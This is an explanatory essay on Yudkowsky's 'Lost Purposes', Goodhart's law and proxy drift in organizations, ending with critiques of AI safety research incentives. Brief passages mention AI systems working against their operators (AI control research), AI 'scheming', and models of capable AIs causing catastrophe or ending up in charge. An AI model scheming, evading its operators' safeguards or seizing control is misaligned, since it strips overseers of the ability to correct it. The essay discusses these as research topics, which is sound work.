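# Yudkowsky's "Lost Purposes" and the drift of safety research organizations toward proxies

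## What the 2007 essay argues

A lost purpose is an activity that people continue even though it no longer serves the goal they adopted it for. The phrase comes from *Lost Purposes*, a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that large organizations are especially prone to this failure, citing examples from schools, Soviet shoe factories and medical journals. Critics have since made a similar charge against AI safety research organizations, though many do not cite him.

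The essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic errors in human thinking. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of its posts before 2009, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page. GreaterWrong (2007), a site that mirrors the later forum LessWrong, dates the essay to 25 November 2007. The essay is in the "Fragile Purposes" part of the Sequences, the collected edition of Yudkowsky's posts.

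### The car door and the chocolate

Yudkowsky explains terminal and instrumental value with the example of someone who wants chocolate. The person has to drive to the supermarket to get it, which requires sitting in the car, which requires a key to open the door. The chocolate has terminal value, which Yudkowsky also calls utility or purpose, because the person wants it for its own sake. The key and the open door have instrumental value, which something has only because it makes a terminal value more likely.

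Expected utility quantifies this by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, then adding up the results: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o). As Yudkowsky writes, "There is no expected utility without utility." Suppose the chocolate is worth 10 units and opening the car door raises the chance of getting it from 0 to 0.9. Ignoring the time and effort of the trip, opening the door is worth 9. If a friend then phones to say the shop has sold out, the chance drops to zero and opening the door is worth nothing, even though the door still works as well as before.

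If an employee is paid each time he opens a car door, because door openings are easy to count, he has no reason to care whether the driver reaches the supermarket or whether anyone eats chocolate. The count of door openings is a proxy, something observable that people pursue or reward in place of a goal that is harder to observe. Yudkowsky's phrase is "intermediate measures".

The argument has five premises:

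1. A subgoal has value only through the end it makes more likely.
2. A single mind can keep track of that dependence, even across a dozen intermediate steps.
3. An organization can reward only what someone can measure, and write into a contract, today.
4. Measures of that kind are leaky: they usually go along with the end, but they can come apart from it.
5. The people who decide are often not the people who live with the results.

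People in a large organization will therefore tend to keep doing whatever earns the reward, even after it stops serving its original purpose. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often this happens. He relies on argument and illustrations, so the strength of his case depends on how well each premise holds up.

### Knowing what the purpose was

A subgoal gets its value from the end it serves, which is close to a truth of decision theory. Applying this to an institution is harder because someone has to say what the institution's end is. Yudkowsky describes a student taking a class in 12th-century knitting patterns. The student needs the class for a bachelor's degree, the bachelor's for a master's, and the master's for a well-paid job, and plans to forget all the material after the exam.

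Hanson accepted the general point in a comment under the essay, but wrote that an observer who thinks an organization has lost its purpose may have mistaken what the purpose is. Schools, for example, may exist to sort students by ability. He later added that he meant a social function, which nobody has to intend consciously.

On this reading, the knitting class is useful to an employer even if the candidate remembers none of it, because the employer learns that she can master dull material on demand. One commenter replied that sorting could hardly require years of sitting in a room. Others suggested that schools mainly look after children during the day, or that they have several purposes at once. The complaint about wasted years is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Hanson's argument, because sorting people inefficiently is a different fault from having forgotten how to teach them. Showing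 that a purpose has been lost requires evidence of what the activity was for, and Yudkowsky gives none for schools beyond naming knowledge as "the original purpose".

### Whether individuals do better

Yudkowsky bases his contrast between individuals and organizations on his own observation. He writes that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. For example, nobody who finds the chocolate shelf empty goes back to the car to slam the door.

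Yudkowsky quotes the Japanese swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who told students that every parry or strike must cut the enemy in the same movement, and asks how a fighter could forget this. He answers that a pupil who learned the art from someone else, rather than devising it himself, may know the parry without knowing the reason for it, and so miss the moment when the usual method fails.

In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good through evidence and reasoning, disputed the contrast, arguing that everyone drifts toward local rewards by default and that individuals resist only with effort. The contributor had been advising a mentor, who began snapping her fingers whenever a remark helped her, and almost immediately noticed an urge to collect snaps instead of thinking about her problem. In another example, air travellers say they want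 legroom but then book the cheapest ticket, so airlines move every cost they can out of the advertised fare.

These are anecdotes, as Yudkowsky's are. Still, the snapping story is awkward for his argument, since the drift happened between two people with no bureaucracy involved. It is weaker evidence against the claim that drift is worse in organizations, because the writer knew what the snaps stood for and caught the problem at once. An employee several departments away from the purpose may lack both the information to notice a problem and a reason to look for one.

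### What an organization can pay for

Yudkowsky writes that organizations "can only reward today what is measurable today", while the consequences that matter often arrive years later. A commenter, mtc, objected that plenty of corporations are sane. mtc argued that a company exists to make money and its owners can see whether it does. If it strays too far from that goal, its profits fall and it eventually goes bust.

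This objection is good where the owners want money, because profit is then very nearly the goal itself. But as mtc conceded, departments within the firm still work to intermediate figures, which can diverge from that goal. Another commenter pointed out that governments bail out firms whose function is essential. The objection also doesn't apply to organizations that sell nothing, such as a ministry or a research institute, because they have no annual figure so close to their purpose.

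Another commenter accepted that large organizations are wasteful but suggested that they may still be worth having, just as computers are despite software bugs. Bugs are also instructions that are followed to the letter but miss the intention, and people tolerate them because the time computers save outweighs the trouble bugs cause many times over. On this view, the sensible response is to create only institutions whose benefits outweigh the losses, then test and revise them often, though the commenter noted that an education system is much harder to test than a program. Yudkowsky's premises don't rule this out, since they are mainly about how purposes get lost, not whether the organization is still worth having.

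### Leaky measures and untrustworthy genies

Yudkowsky uses "leaky generalizations", the title of an essay he had posted three days earlier, to mean rules that usually hold but sometimes fail. For example, the number of shoes a factory makes is normally a fair guide to how many people have warm feet. In his telling, one Soviet factory beat its quota by making tiny shoes, and another reported cut, unassembled leather as shoes. Their superiors did not look closely because they wanted to report success too. He cites no source for either story. Goodhart's law is the related observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

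He then compares bureaucrats to "untrustworthy genies". A genie grants a wish as worded. When people ask a friend for something, they leave most of what they care about unspoken, and the friend fills it in. A genie with other values does not, so the wish can turn out badly even if the genie bears no malice. An official who is ordered to raise test scores but has no stake in what the children know is in much the same position. Yudkowsky extends the comparison to people who imagine instructing an AI. He complains that they add wish after wish that seems good to them, and never ask what made each one seem good or whether the genie would agree.

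### The schools

The longest example is No Child Left Behind, a 2001 United States law that required regular tests in mathematics and reading. Yudkowsky argues that politicians passed it because they must look busy to voters this year, whereas the children will look for jobs fifteen years later. The bureaucrats under those politicians have to show progress that somebody can measure within the year. Textbook publishers don't want to make bad books, but they cram in subjects because purchasing committees compare books by how many they cover, and the fourth-grade committee does not coordinate with the third-grade one. Teachers get through less than a quarter of the book before the year ends, and the next teacher starts over. Teachers might complain, but they do not make the decisions and their own future is not at stake. The child, who actually uses the knowledge, cannot pay, vote or sit on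 a committee. Parents can, but they do not attend the classes, and they judge politicians by appearances.

The National Academies' *The Challenges Facing California*, an account of a 2009 meeting on science education, contains independent testimony for part of this. It reports a complaint by Bruce Alberts, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, that publishers stuffed textbooks with material. He gave another reason for it, which was that each state had written its own standards and publishers tried to satisfy several at once. One seventh-grade book he cited spent two sentences on the endoplasmic reticulum, a structure inside cells, and then asked pupils to write a sentence using the term correctly, which they could do by copying.

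Yudkowsky's figures on science teaching are nearly right. He wrote that 80% of Bay Area teachers from kindergarten to fifth grade spent less than an hour a week on science and that 16% spent none. Education Week's *The Status of Science Education in Bay Area Elementary Schools* (November 2007) gave the same percentages from a survey by the Lawrence Hall of Science at Berkeley and WestEd, a research nonprofit. But its 80% covered teachers who spent 60 minutes or less, including the 16% who spent none. Teachers in a separate 2002 study had reported 125 minutes a week.

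The evidence partly supports his explanation, which he offered as hearsay. Teachers and districts reported teaching less science after the law took effect, and many districts with schools in trouble over their mathematics and reading scores reported teaching little or none. But 41% of the teachers also felt unprepared to teach science, compared with 4% for mathematics, and California's support money for science had fallen by about two-thirds in seven years. A later statewide survey, in WestEd's *High Hopes* (2011), also supports his explanation. About 81% of elementary teachers called the emphasis on English and mathematics a major or moderate obstacle to teaching science, and one described having to "sneak it in and close the door". The share teaching science for 60 minutes or less was 40%, but this survey covered the whole state, so comparing that figure with the earlier one does not show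 a recovery.

Yudkowsky went well beyond this evidence when he wrote that virtually all classroom time was now spent on test preparation. He also vaguely remembered a school where taking mandatory tests took up 40% of the time, but admitted that he could not find the source. A commenter calculated that this would mean more than two hours of tests every day.

Several commenters defended the tests as measures. One thought it would take real incompetence to design a reading test that a child could pass without being able to read, and argued that "teaching to the test" does little harm in classrooms where many pupils cannot read or do basic arithmetic. Another, whose parents had both taught and then become administrators in a tough Midwestern district, said they already knew which schools were failing but could cite the scores to make action politically possible, a use quite unlike the test's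 official purpose.

These replies weaken the premise about leaky measures for basic skills, where the test closely matches the goal. They do not address the loss of subjects outside the test. In the 2011 survey, science time rose most clearly in fifth grade, the only elementary year with a state science test. A commenter under the essay had already proposed adding science to the test. Alberts's textbook exercise suggests how that could be done badly.

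Yudkowsky offers a one-line remedy, "Make the politicians go to school." Legislators who had to sit through the lessons would see what they were like and suffer if they were bad, which would restore some of the missing information and incentive. But no one would learn from this how the children fare in their jobs fifteen years later. One commenter proposed tying teachers' pensions to their pupils' eventual earnings, which would take those later outcomes into account. Another answered that earnings depend so heavily on the economy that teachers would learn nothing from the reward and become demoralized.

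### Medicine, physics and the significance threshold

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Medical journals have long treated findings with p < 0.05 as significant. Yudkowsky notes that some have suggested most such findings are false, and asks why any researcher would adopt a higher standard when it requires bigger grants and yields fewer publications.

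His source was Ioannidis (2005), *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which uses a model and simulations rather than a count of false findings. Let R be the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests, 1 − β the chance that a study detects a true one (its power), and α the significance threshold. The share of significant findings that are true is then (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α). With a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, this comes to 0.80/0.85, or 94%, at even odds and 0.08/0.13, or 62%, at odds of one to ten. The threshold alone does not make most findings false in either case. Ioannidis gets much lower figures by adding a term for bias, meaning analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. He puts the chance that a finding is true at about 85% for a good, large randomized trial and about 20% for a well-powered exploratory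 study in epidemiology at odds of one to ten.

The bias term is an assumption, and critics had attacked the model before Yudkowsky wrote. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they called the proof partly circular because, under the model, no study can provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis replied that large trials are a minority of the literature. By 2014, in *How to Make More Published Research True*, he was writing that "many" findings are false or exaggerated.

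Later researchers worked from published results. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, used p-values from the abstracts of five leading journals to estimate that 14% of reported positive results were false. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, improved the method and applied it only to clinical trials. They estimated that the largest share of false positives consistent with the data was 13%, with an interval from 8% to 21%. They also found clear publication bias, which inflates the reported effects.

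Laboratory biology looks worse. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026) covers the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative's 143 replications of 56 experiments. The Einstein Foundation (2025), which gave the project an award, reports success rates of 15–45%. A failed replication does not prove the original false, but rates this low make Yudkowsky's "majority" plausible for some kinds of biomedical research, though it is wrong for trials in the leading journals.

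His point about the threshold holds up better than the headline claim. *Estimating the historical minimum false‐positive risk of statistically significant reported outcomes* (Huber, 2026) examined trials in anaesthesia and pain medicine, assuming even odds that a treatment works. For results with p below 0.005, the median minimum risk of a false positive was about zero. For results that only just reached significance, with p between 0.01 and 0.05, it was 23%. These made up roughly a third of the significant results.

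Yudkowsky's aside that physics journals require p < 0.0001, as if physicists had some purpose beyond publishing, is less precise. He names no journal. Particle physicists customarily claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, a p-value of about 0.0000003, but physics as a whole has no single rule. A commenter explained the strictness more simply, saying physicists run so many tests that they would announce false detections every other day at a threshold of 0.05.

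### Whether people can learn it

Yudkowsky ends the essay hoping to turn his lifelong "abhorrence to lost purposes" into a skill that others can learn. He traces the abhorrence to being told as a small child that a Hebrew prayer would work whether or not he understood the words. The skill would be to ask which higher goal each step completes. He calls a sane corporation, let alone a sane civilization, a distant dream. One reader who came back to the essay years later thought that AI safety, among other movements, had suffered from lacking this skill.

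In July 2011 a LessWrong post, *Those Who Aspire to Perfection*, complained that nobody had put visible effort into teaching the skill. A reply became a separate post, *Be Not Averse to Lost Purposes* (2011), which agreed about the skill but argued that Yudkowsky's aversion to lost purposes was the wrong way to acquire it. The post argued that if noticing a lost purpose is always painful, people unconsciously learn to stop noticing. And because lost purposes are everywhere and no one person can fix most of them, a strong aversion also tends to depress people and impair their thinking.

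Yudkowsky suggests that a feeling like curiosity might let people treat a lost purpose as something to repair. Shame about ignorance makes people hide it, whereas curious people admit it cheerfully because they want to learn. Blame makes this harder with lost purposes, because people hold one another responsible for plans in a way they do not for simple ignorance. But most social systems evolved more than they were designed, so he suggests expecting lost purposes as an experienced programmer expects bugs, and saving indignation for people who carry on once the consequences are clear. His argument rests on introspection and analogy, and he admits that he does not know how to produce the feeling. A commenter wondered whether it might just be flow, the pleasure of absorption in a task, but noted that people can reach flow by meeting goals that do not serve their purposes.

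## How lost purposes differ from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns a measure, while a lost purpose concerns an activity, so either can occur without the other, and they need different remedies. Yudkowsky never mentions Goodhart's law in *Lost Purposes*, but the two ideas are easy to confuse. LessWrong's page on Goodhart's law even explains the law with the Soviet factory that made tiny shoes.

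### A remark about the money supply

In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, as a step toward controlling inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances might have explained some of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

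At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a more theoretical argument that people change their behaviour when the government changes its policy, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to do so. Yudkowsky describes the same behaviour in the officials above the shoe factories.

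The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. She drew on a similar sentence that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone expects them to get one. Her version is broader than Goodhart's and stronger, since he described only a tendency.

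### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complained that the term had become ambiguous and distinguished four mechanisms. In each, optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. A research team might want useful results but be unable to observe usefulness in advance.

- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for the error in it. The team funds the proposal with the highest review score, and the results are good but fall short of the score because the reviewers happened to be generous.
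- Extremal: the relationship held over the range people had observed, but fails outside it. Longer drafts have usually been more thorough, so the team picks a 300-page draft that turns out to be mostly pasted computer output.
- Causal: somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. The leader notices that successful projects have long laboratory notebooks and orders everyone to write more, which lengthens the notebooks but doesn't improve the projects.
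- Adversarial: somebody with other goals exploits the proxy. A researcher who wants a promotion learns that the leader counts papers, so she splits one result into three.

Any inexact measure produces regressional effects, even when nobody behaves badly. Extremal and causal effects don't require bad behavior either. Only the adversarial mechanism matches Yudkowsky's paid door opener.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial cases further. In some, people know which metric a regulator uses and corrupt it for their own ends, much as the psychologist Donald Campbell had warned about social statistics. In others, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. They call this a cobra effect, after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. They also note that the mechanisms often occur together.

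### Merton's displacement of goals

Sociologists had described something closer to a lost purpose decades before either Goodhart or Yudkowsky. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), Robert Merton wrote of groups in which "activities originally conceived as instrumental are transmuted into ends in themselves". Members forget the original purposes and cling to the prescribed conduct almost obsessively. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he applied the idea to officials and called the process displacement of goals, whereby "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

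Yudkowsky uses the same pair of terms, without citing Merton, when he asks how silly it would be to imagine instrumental value "leaving terminal value in the dust". He is making a point about decision theory, whereas Merton is describing what officials come to care about. A bureaucracy needs its staff to apply rules reliably, so it encourages devotion to the rules, and the staff then apply them even in situations the rule-makers never foresaw.

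Merton's official sincerely values the rule, whereas Yudkowsky's door opener values his pay and would stop opening doors if the payments stopped. Changing the incentives would therefore change the door opener's behavior but might not change the official's. Yudkowsky's classmates, who were willing to recite Hebrew prayers without knowing what the words meant, look more like Merton's official. Both kinds of case count as lost purposes because the activity continues whether people value it for itself or for the reward.

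### Three cases

To distinguish a Goodhart effect from a lost purpose, it helps to ask separately whether anyone is optimizing for a measure and whether the activity still serves its purpose.

If a funder ranks proposals by noisy review scores and supports those at the top, the winners will tend to fall short of their scores. This is regressional Goodhart. But the funder has not lost her purpose, because she still wants results, the scores still help her find them, and she would switch to a better method if she heard of one.

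Suppose a team builds a test because it fears a particular kind of attack on an AI system. The team later abandons that threat model (its account of who might cause harm and how) but keeps updating the test every month because the task is on the schedule. The test has lost its purpose, but there is no Goodhart effect, because nobody gains from a high score or tries to raise it, and the test still measures what it always did. Someone has to ask what the test is for and then stop maintaining it, since making it more accurate would not help.

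The Soviet shoe quota was an example of both Goodhart's law and a lost purpose. Pressure to raise the count made it useless as a measure of whether people had warm feet, yet production continued. A quota for each size would have fixed the problem of tiny shoes but not that of cut leather, and officials who cared only about the figures had little reason to look for the next loophole.

### Choosing by a noisy score

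The numbers in this and later illustrations are invented. Suppose each of 100 projects has a true value V, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its review score S is V plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. Half of the variance in scores then comes from real differences in value, and a project's expected true value, given its score, is half that score (E(V | S) = S/2).

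The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages about 3.55. The project with that score has an expected value of half that, or 1.77, so a funder who took the score at face value would be badly disappointed. But a project picked at random has an expected value of 0, and a perfect judge would average only 2.51. Choosing by the noisy score achieves about 71% of what perfect knowledge could, so an imperfect proxy can be much better than none.

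In this model, screening more projects helps. With 1,000 projects, the top scorer has an expected value of 2.29, although the project with the highest true value now averages 3.24. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares the economics of AI with physics, shows that in general the real share of the gain in score stays fixed as the number of candidates grows, so real improvement and waste increase together.

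### When more selection does harm

That result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. The result changes if one proposal in fifty is a fake that always scores 20 and is worth 0. A funder who picks the top scorer from 100 proposals then has an 87% chance of choosing a fake, and the expected value of her choice drops from 1.77 to about 0.24. With only ten proposals, the expected value would be about 0.89, so she does worse by searching more.

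In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) formally study what happens to the goal as the score needed for selection rises without limit, and define four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as the required score rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score stops being informative among the selected, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
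| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls toward its minimum |

When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among projects that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal is then roughly m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the expected goal is half the threshold, as in the first illustration. In the benign case, the top-scoring projects are far better than average as a group, but their scores barely distinguish between them, so funders could choose among them by lot and do almost as well as choosing by score.

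Heavy-tailed errors, for which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, are more dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where the largest errors tend to occur in the worst projects. The expected goal falls toward zero in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where b now measures how quickly the error's tail thins out. With b = 3, doubling an already high threshold m cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. Surprisingly, thinner tails make the decline faster in this example, because an extreme error is then a stronger sign of a bad project.

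In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a pessimistic conclusion about AI training from this line of work. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they cannot know how the error in their objective is distributed or where further optimization will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues call the strong outcome a plausible default and want a principled limit on optimization. Not knowing the tail of that distribution is a good reason for caution but a weaker reason to expect the worst case, especially as they acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

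*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an AI system that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what is wanted. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also yields valuable outcomes. The funder who does better with ten proposals than with a hundred is in a similar position, though a committee ranking proposals exerts far less optimization pressure than a superintelligent system and can learn from the first fake proposal.

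Not every proxy turns harmful, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. It recommends validating a proxy under the pressures it will face. For a funder, that would mean following up the projects with the highest scores, since a random sample of 100 ordinary projects could look fine but provide little evidence about the top scorers.

### Rewarding a score

In the first illustration, the projects stayed the same whether or not anyone scored them, but people change what they do when somebody rewards them. In a second illustration, a researcher has ten units of effort to divide between a hard problem and some easy papers.

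| Use of one unit of effort | True value | Visible score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 3 | 1 |
| Easy papers | 1 | 3 |

If her employer rewards the score, she puts all ten units into easy papers, which produces a score of 30 and a value of 10. Putting them all into the hard problem would have produced a score of 10 and a value of 30. An even split would have produced 20 of each, so the employer would have gotten more value from a researcher who ignored the reward and divided her time equally. But her score would have been 20 instead of 30, so anyone watching only the score would think the reward had worked.

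Economists call this a multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. When effort on one task leaves less for the others, stronger rewards for the measurable tasks reduce effort on the rest. Their model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. A fixed wage gives the researcher no financial reason to prefer easy papers, but also none to work hard on anything else, so it suits people who already care about the problem.

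Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument relies on the worker's dislike of risk. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives even to a worker who is indifferent to risk. In a 2002 paper, Baker, an economist, separated the noise in a measure from its distortion, meaning how far it pulls effort in the wrong direction. The score in this illustration has no noise but is badly distorted. One way to express the distortion is the cosine of the angle between the values (3, 1) and the scores (1, 3), which is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 0.6. A measure that rewarded effort in exactly the right proportions would have a cosine of 1.

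So an employer may sensibly put little weight on a precise measure. A school system can learn a lot from standardized tests but still decide not to pay teachers by the results, because such pay would encourage them to teach to the test.

Rewarding a proxy also does more damage the more easily people can shift effort away from the real goal. If the researcher's contract reserved nine of her ten units of effort for the hard problem, the score would influence only the last one, and the total value would be 28.

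The easy papers in this illustration still have some value, so it shows a Goodhart effect but not yet a lost purpose. The purpose would be lost if the papers stopped helping anyone and the researcher kept writing them for the score.

### Long chains

Yudkowsky also blames the distance between an action and its result: "With every intervening link, information is lost, incentive is lost." To illustrate the loss of information, suppose each link in a chain depends linearly on only the link before it, with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation across the whole chain is the product of the separate correlations, so two links leave 0.64 and five leave 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

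The connection in this chain fades because each person looks only at the previous step, even though nobody is gaming anything or putting pressure on a measure. In the model with 100 projects and bell-curve errors, the expected value of the top scorer is 2.51 times the correlation between score and value. That would be 2.01 for a score one link from the goal and 0.82 for a score five links away. Even 0.82 is better than choosing at random, but the calculation leaves out the incentives that Yudkowsky thinks disappear along with the information.

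It also assumes that nobody can see past the neighbouring link, though Yudkowsky's shopper can. An organization can do something similar by checking distant results directly, for instance by asking five years later whether anyone used a piece of research. Answers that had a correlation of only 0.5 with the real goal would still be a better guide than the last link in the chain.

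## Publication and status as substitute goals in safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from systems that mostly do not exist yet. If it works, the harm never happens, and it is hard to tell which project deserves the credit. Papers, jobs and reputations, however, come within months. Yudkowsky saw the same gap in ordinary science when he wrote sarcastically in *Lost Purposes* that "the whole point of science is to publish lots of papers".

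Even a catalog of the field tends to favor what people can already publish. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tried to include early-stage work but concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody could already write a paper about.

Only one critic in this section, a reader commenting under the essay, presents the complaint as an application of *Lost Purposes*. Yudkowsky came close in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AI, where he complained that most people in the field work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper about it. This is his earlier argument about measurable rewards, though he doesn't name the essay.

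### Fellows in a hurry

Many people enter the field through fellowships, short programs that pair a newcomer with an experienced mentor. In 2026 a LessWrong contributor described one-to-one conversations with about 75 fellows at five of these programs (ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal). The contributor thought that a large fraction of researchers in such programs could not explain step by step how AI might cause a catastrophe, write down their own threat model and notice where they were deferring to others, or predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question.

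According to the post, this happens because of how the programs work. They last 8–12 weeks, so a fellow who spent three weeks questioning the premises would use at least a quarter of that time. Mentors usually want help with their own agendas. Employers can read a paper, but they can't easily see that an applicant now understands the problem better. The most confused fellows are also the least likely to admit it, because they fear seeming not to belong. Like the researcher in the effort calculation, they spend their time on work that an employer will see.

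This is one person's impression from informal conversations, some of them career chats, and the sample leans toward governance. The contributor didn't test the fellows or compare the research of those who could explain the risk with that of those who couldn't. They also conceded that many researchers develop their best intuitions by doing research, and that a program that pushes for output is probably better than one that produces "30 deeply confused people and zero papers". One commenter doubted that confusion was the right sign to look for, and offered a short threat model in which machines that are smarter than people, pursue goals, learn, and can easily copy themselves will end up in charge.

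A more specific case appears in a comment under Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, worked on "control", safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system works against its operators. The commenter thought that Redwood had reasons specific to its situation, and that many junior researchers copied the work without knowing those reasons and largely wasted their time. They resemble Musashi's pupils, who learned to parry without learning why. Training programs had the junior researchers running experiments by the third day, though they might have done better to read for six weeks first. The commenter suspected that mentors would have welcomed requests for time to read, in which case some of the pressure was imaginary.

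### The streetlight

A field can drift because fellows never examine their reasons, but it can also drift when everyone in it is thoughtful. Alignment researcher John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) begins with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth argues that most of the field similarly works on problems because they are easy, whether or not they matter for human survival.

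His main explanation is selection. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its sensors have been fooled. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. After a few months Alice correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob has some small results, so he stays and funders keep paying him.

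Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 an easy one, and that each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second leave. After two years, 2 people are still working on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. This happens without anyone chasing a reward or changing their mind about which problem matters more, so telling researchers to be more sincere would not help.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. In his example, Carol also studies latent knowledge, and realizes that tampering with sensors could hide the failures she needs to learn from. She can't see where to begin, so she returns to something easier and justifies it afterward. Wentworth thinks people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc are more likely to see where to begin, and he blames the effective altruism movement's student clubs for recruiting too few of them.

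Wentworth says he takes the streetlighting for granted and is only explaining it. This leaves a large gap in his argument because, as he acknowledges, selection favors easy problems even when they are the right ones to work on. A later reviewer argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization by tractability, that most work in many fields is poor, and that he was wrong about the technical background of trainees in one large program. Another commenter doubted that people flinch as Carol does, since the field rewards anyone who points out an important new difficulty. An organizer of a theory conference that Wentworth had praised found his blanket dismissal silly and named research on debate as vitally important.

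The selection model explains how a field could drift without anyone noticing, but whether safety research has drifted depends on whether Bob's small results are useful taken together.

### Publishing too little

Publication also exposes work to people who don't share its assumptions, and a field that cares less about papers can lose that check. In late 2025, Celia Ford argued in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI publication Transformer, that safety researchers had escaped the slowness of universities by building a small world of their own. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. By then, it had put more than $205 million into its program on advanced AI since January 2024.

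Safety researchers often post on LessWrong rather than submit to journals, since even a fast conference takes about three months and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews. But natural language processing researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, tend to reinvent existing methods. Other academics compared research on AI "scheming" to ape language studies from fifty years earlier, in which confirmation bias misled a close-knit group of believers. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual academic venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

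Companies hold back papers for other reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that reviewers outside the research team mostly worried about how a paper would look, which discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish.

In 2018, MIRI adopted a policy of keeping its research internal by default, because it feared that its results might help others build more capable AI. Ngo counts this as evidence of integrity, since MIRI gave up prestige for the sake of its goal. The policy also removed one incentive to work on whatever would make a good paper.

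The drawback of withholding research is that outsiders can't correct it. The lead of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replying to Ngo, argued that this kind of secrecy holds back science. Secrecy also makes drift harder to detect, because an institute that has stopped making progress looks much the same from outside as one that is withholding dangerous discoveries. The Anthropic lead now publishes less too, partly because the work is mundane and partly because it involves company secrets or makes models more valuable to sell. An outsider who only counted papers could not tell this drop in publishing from MIRI's restraint.

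### Prestige and careerists

*Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), by one of the people who built LessWrong, includes a parable about a scientist whose new theory attracts a crowd of researchers. Some of them publish flashy, careless results on easier, related problems, and their success attracts others. The scientist dislikes conflict and doesn't think it's her job to police them, and after twenty years the original problems are still unsolved. The lesson is that a movement's ability to attract people and money can outgrow its ability to keep them working toward its purpose.

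In the comments, the writer applies the parable, which is not itself evidence, to AI safety. The writer estimates that more than half of the field's talent works at the leading AI companies, and that opinion about how hard alignment is therefore tends to follow what suits those companies. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up under 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and under 1% at one. If both figures are about right, most of the field's talent works at companies that have other priorities and where safety staff are a small minority.

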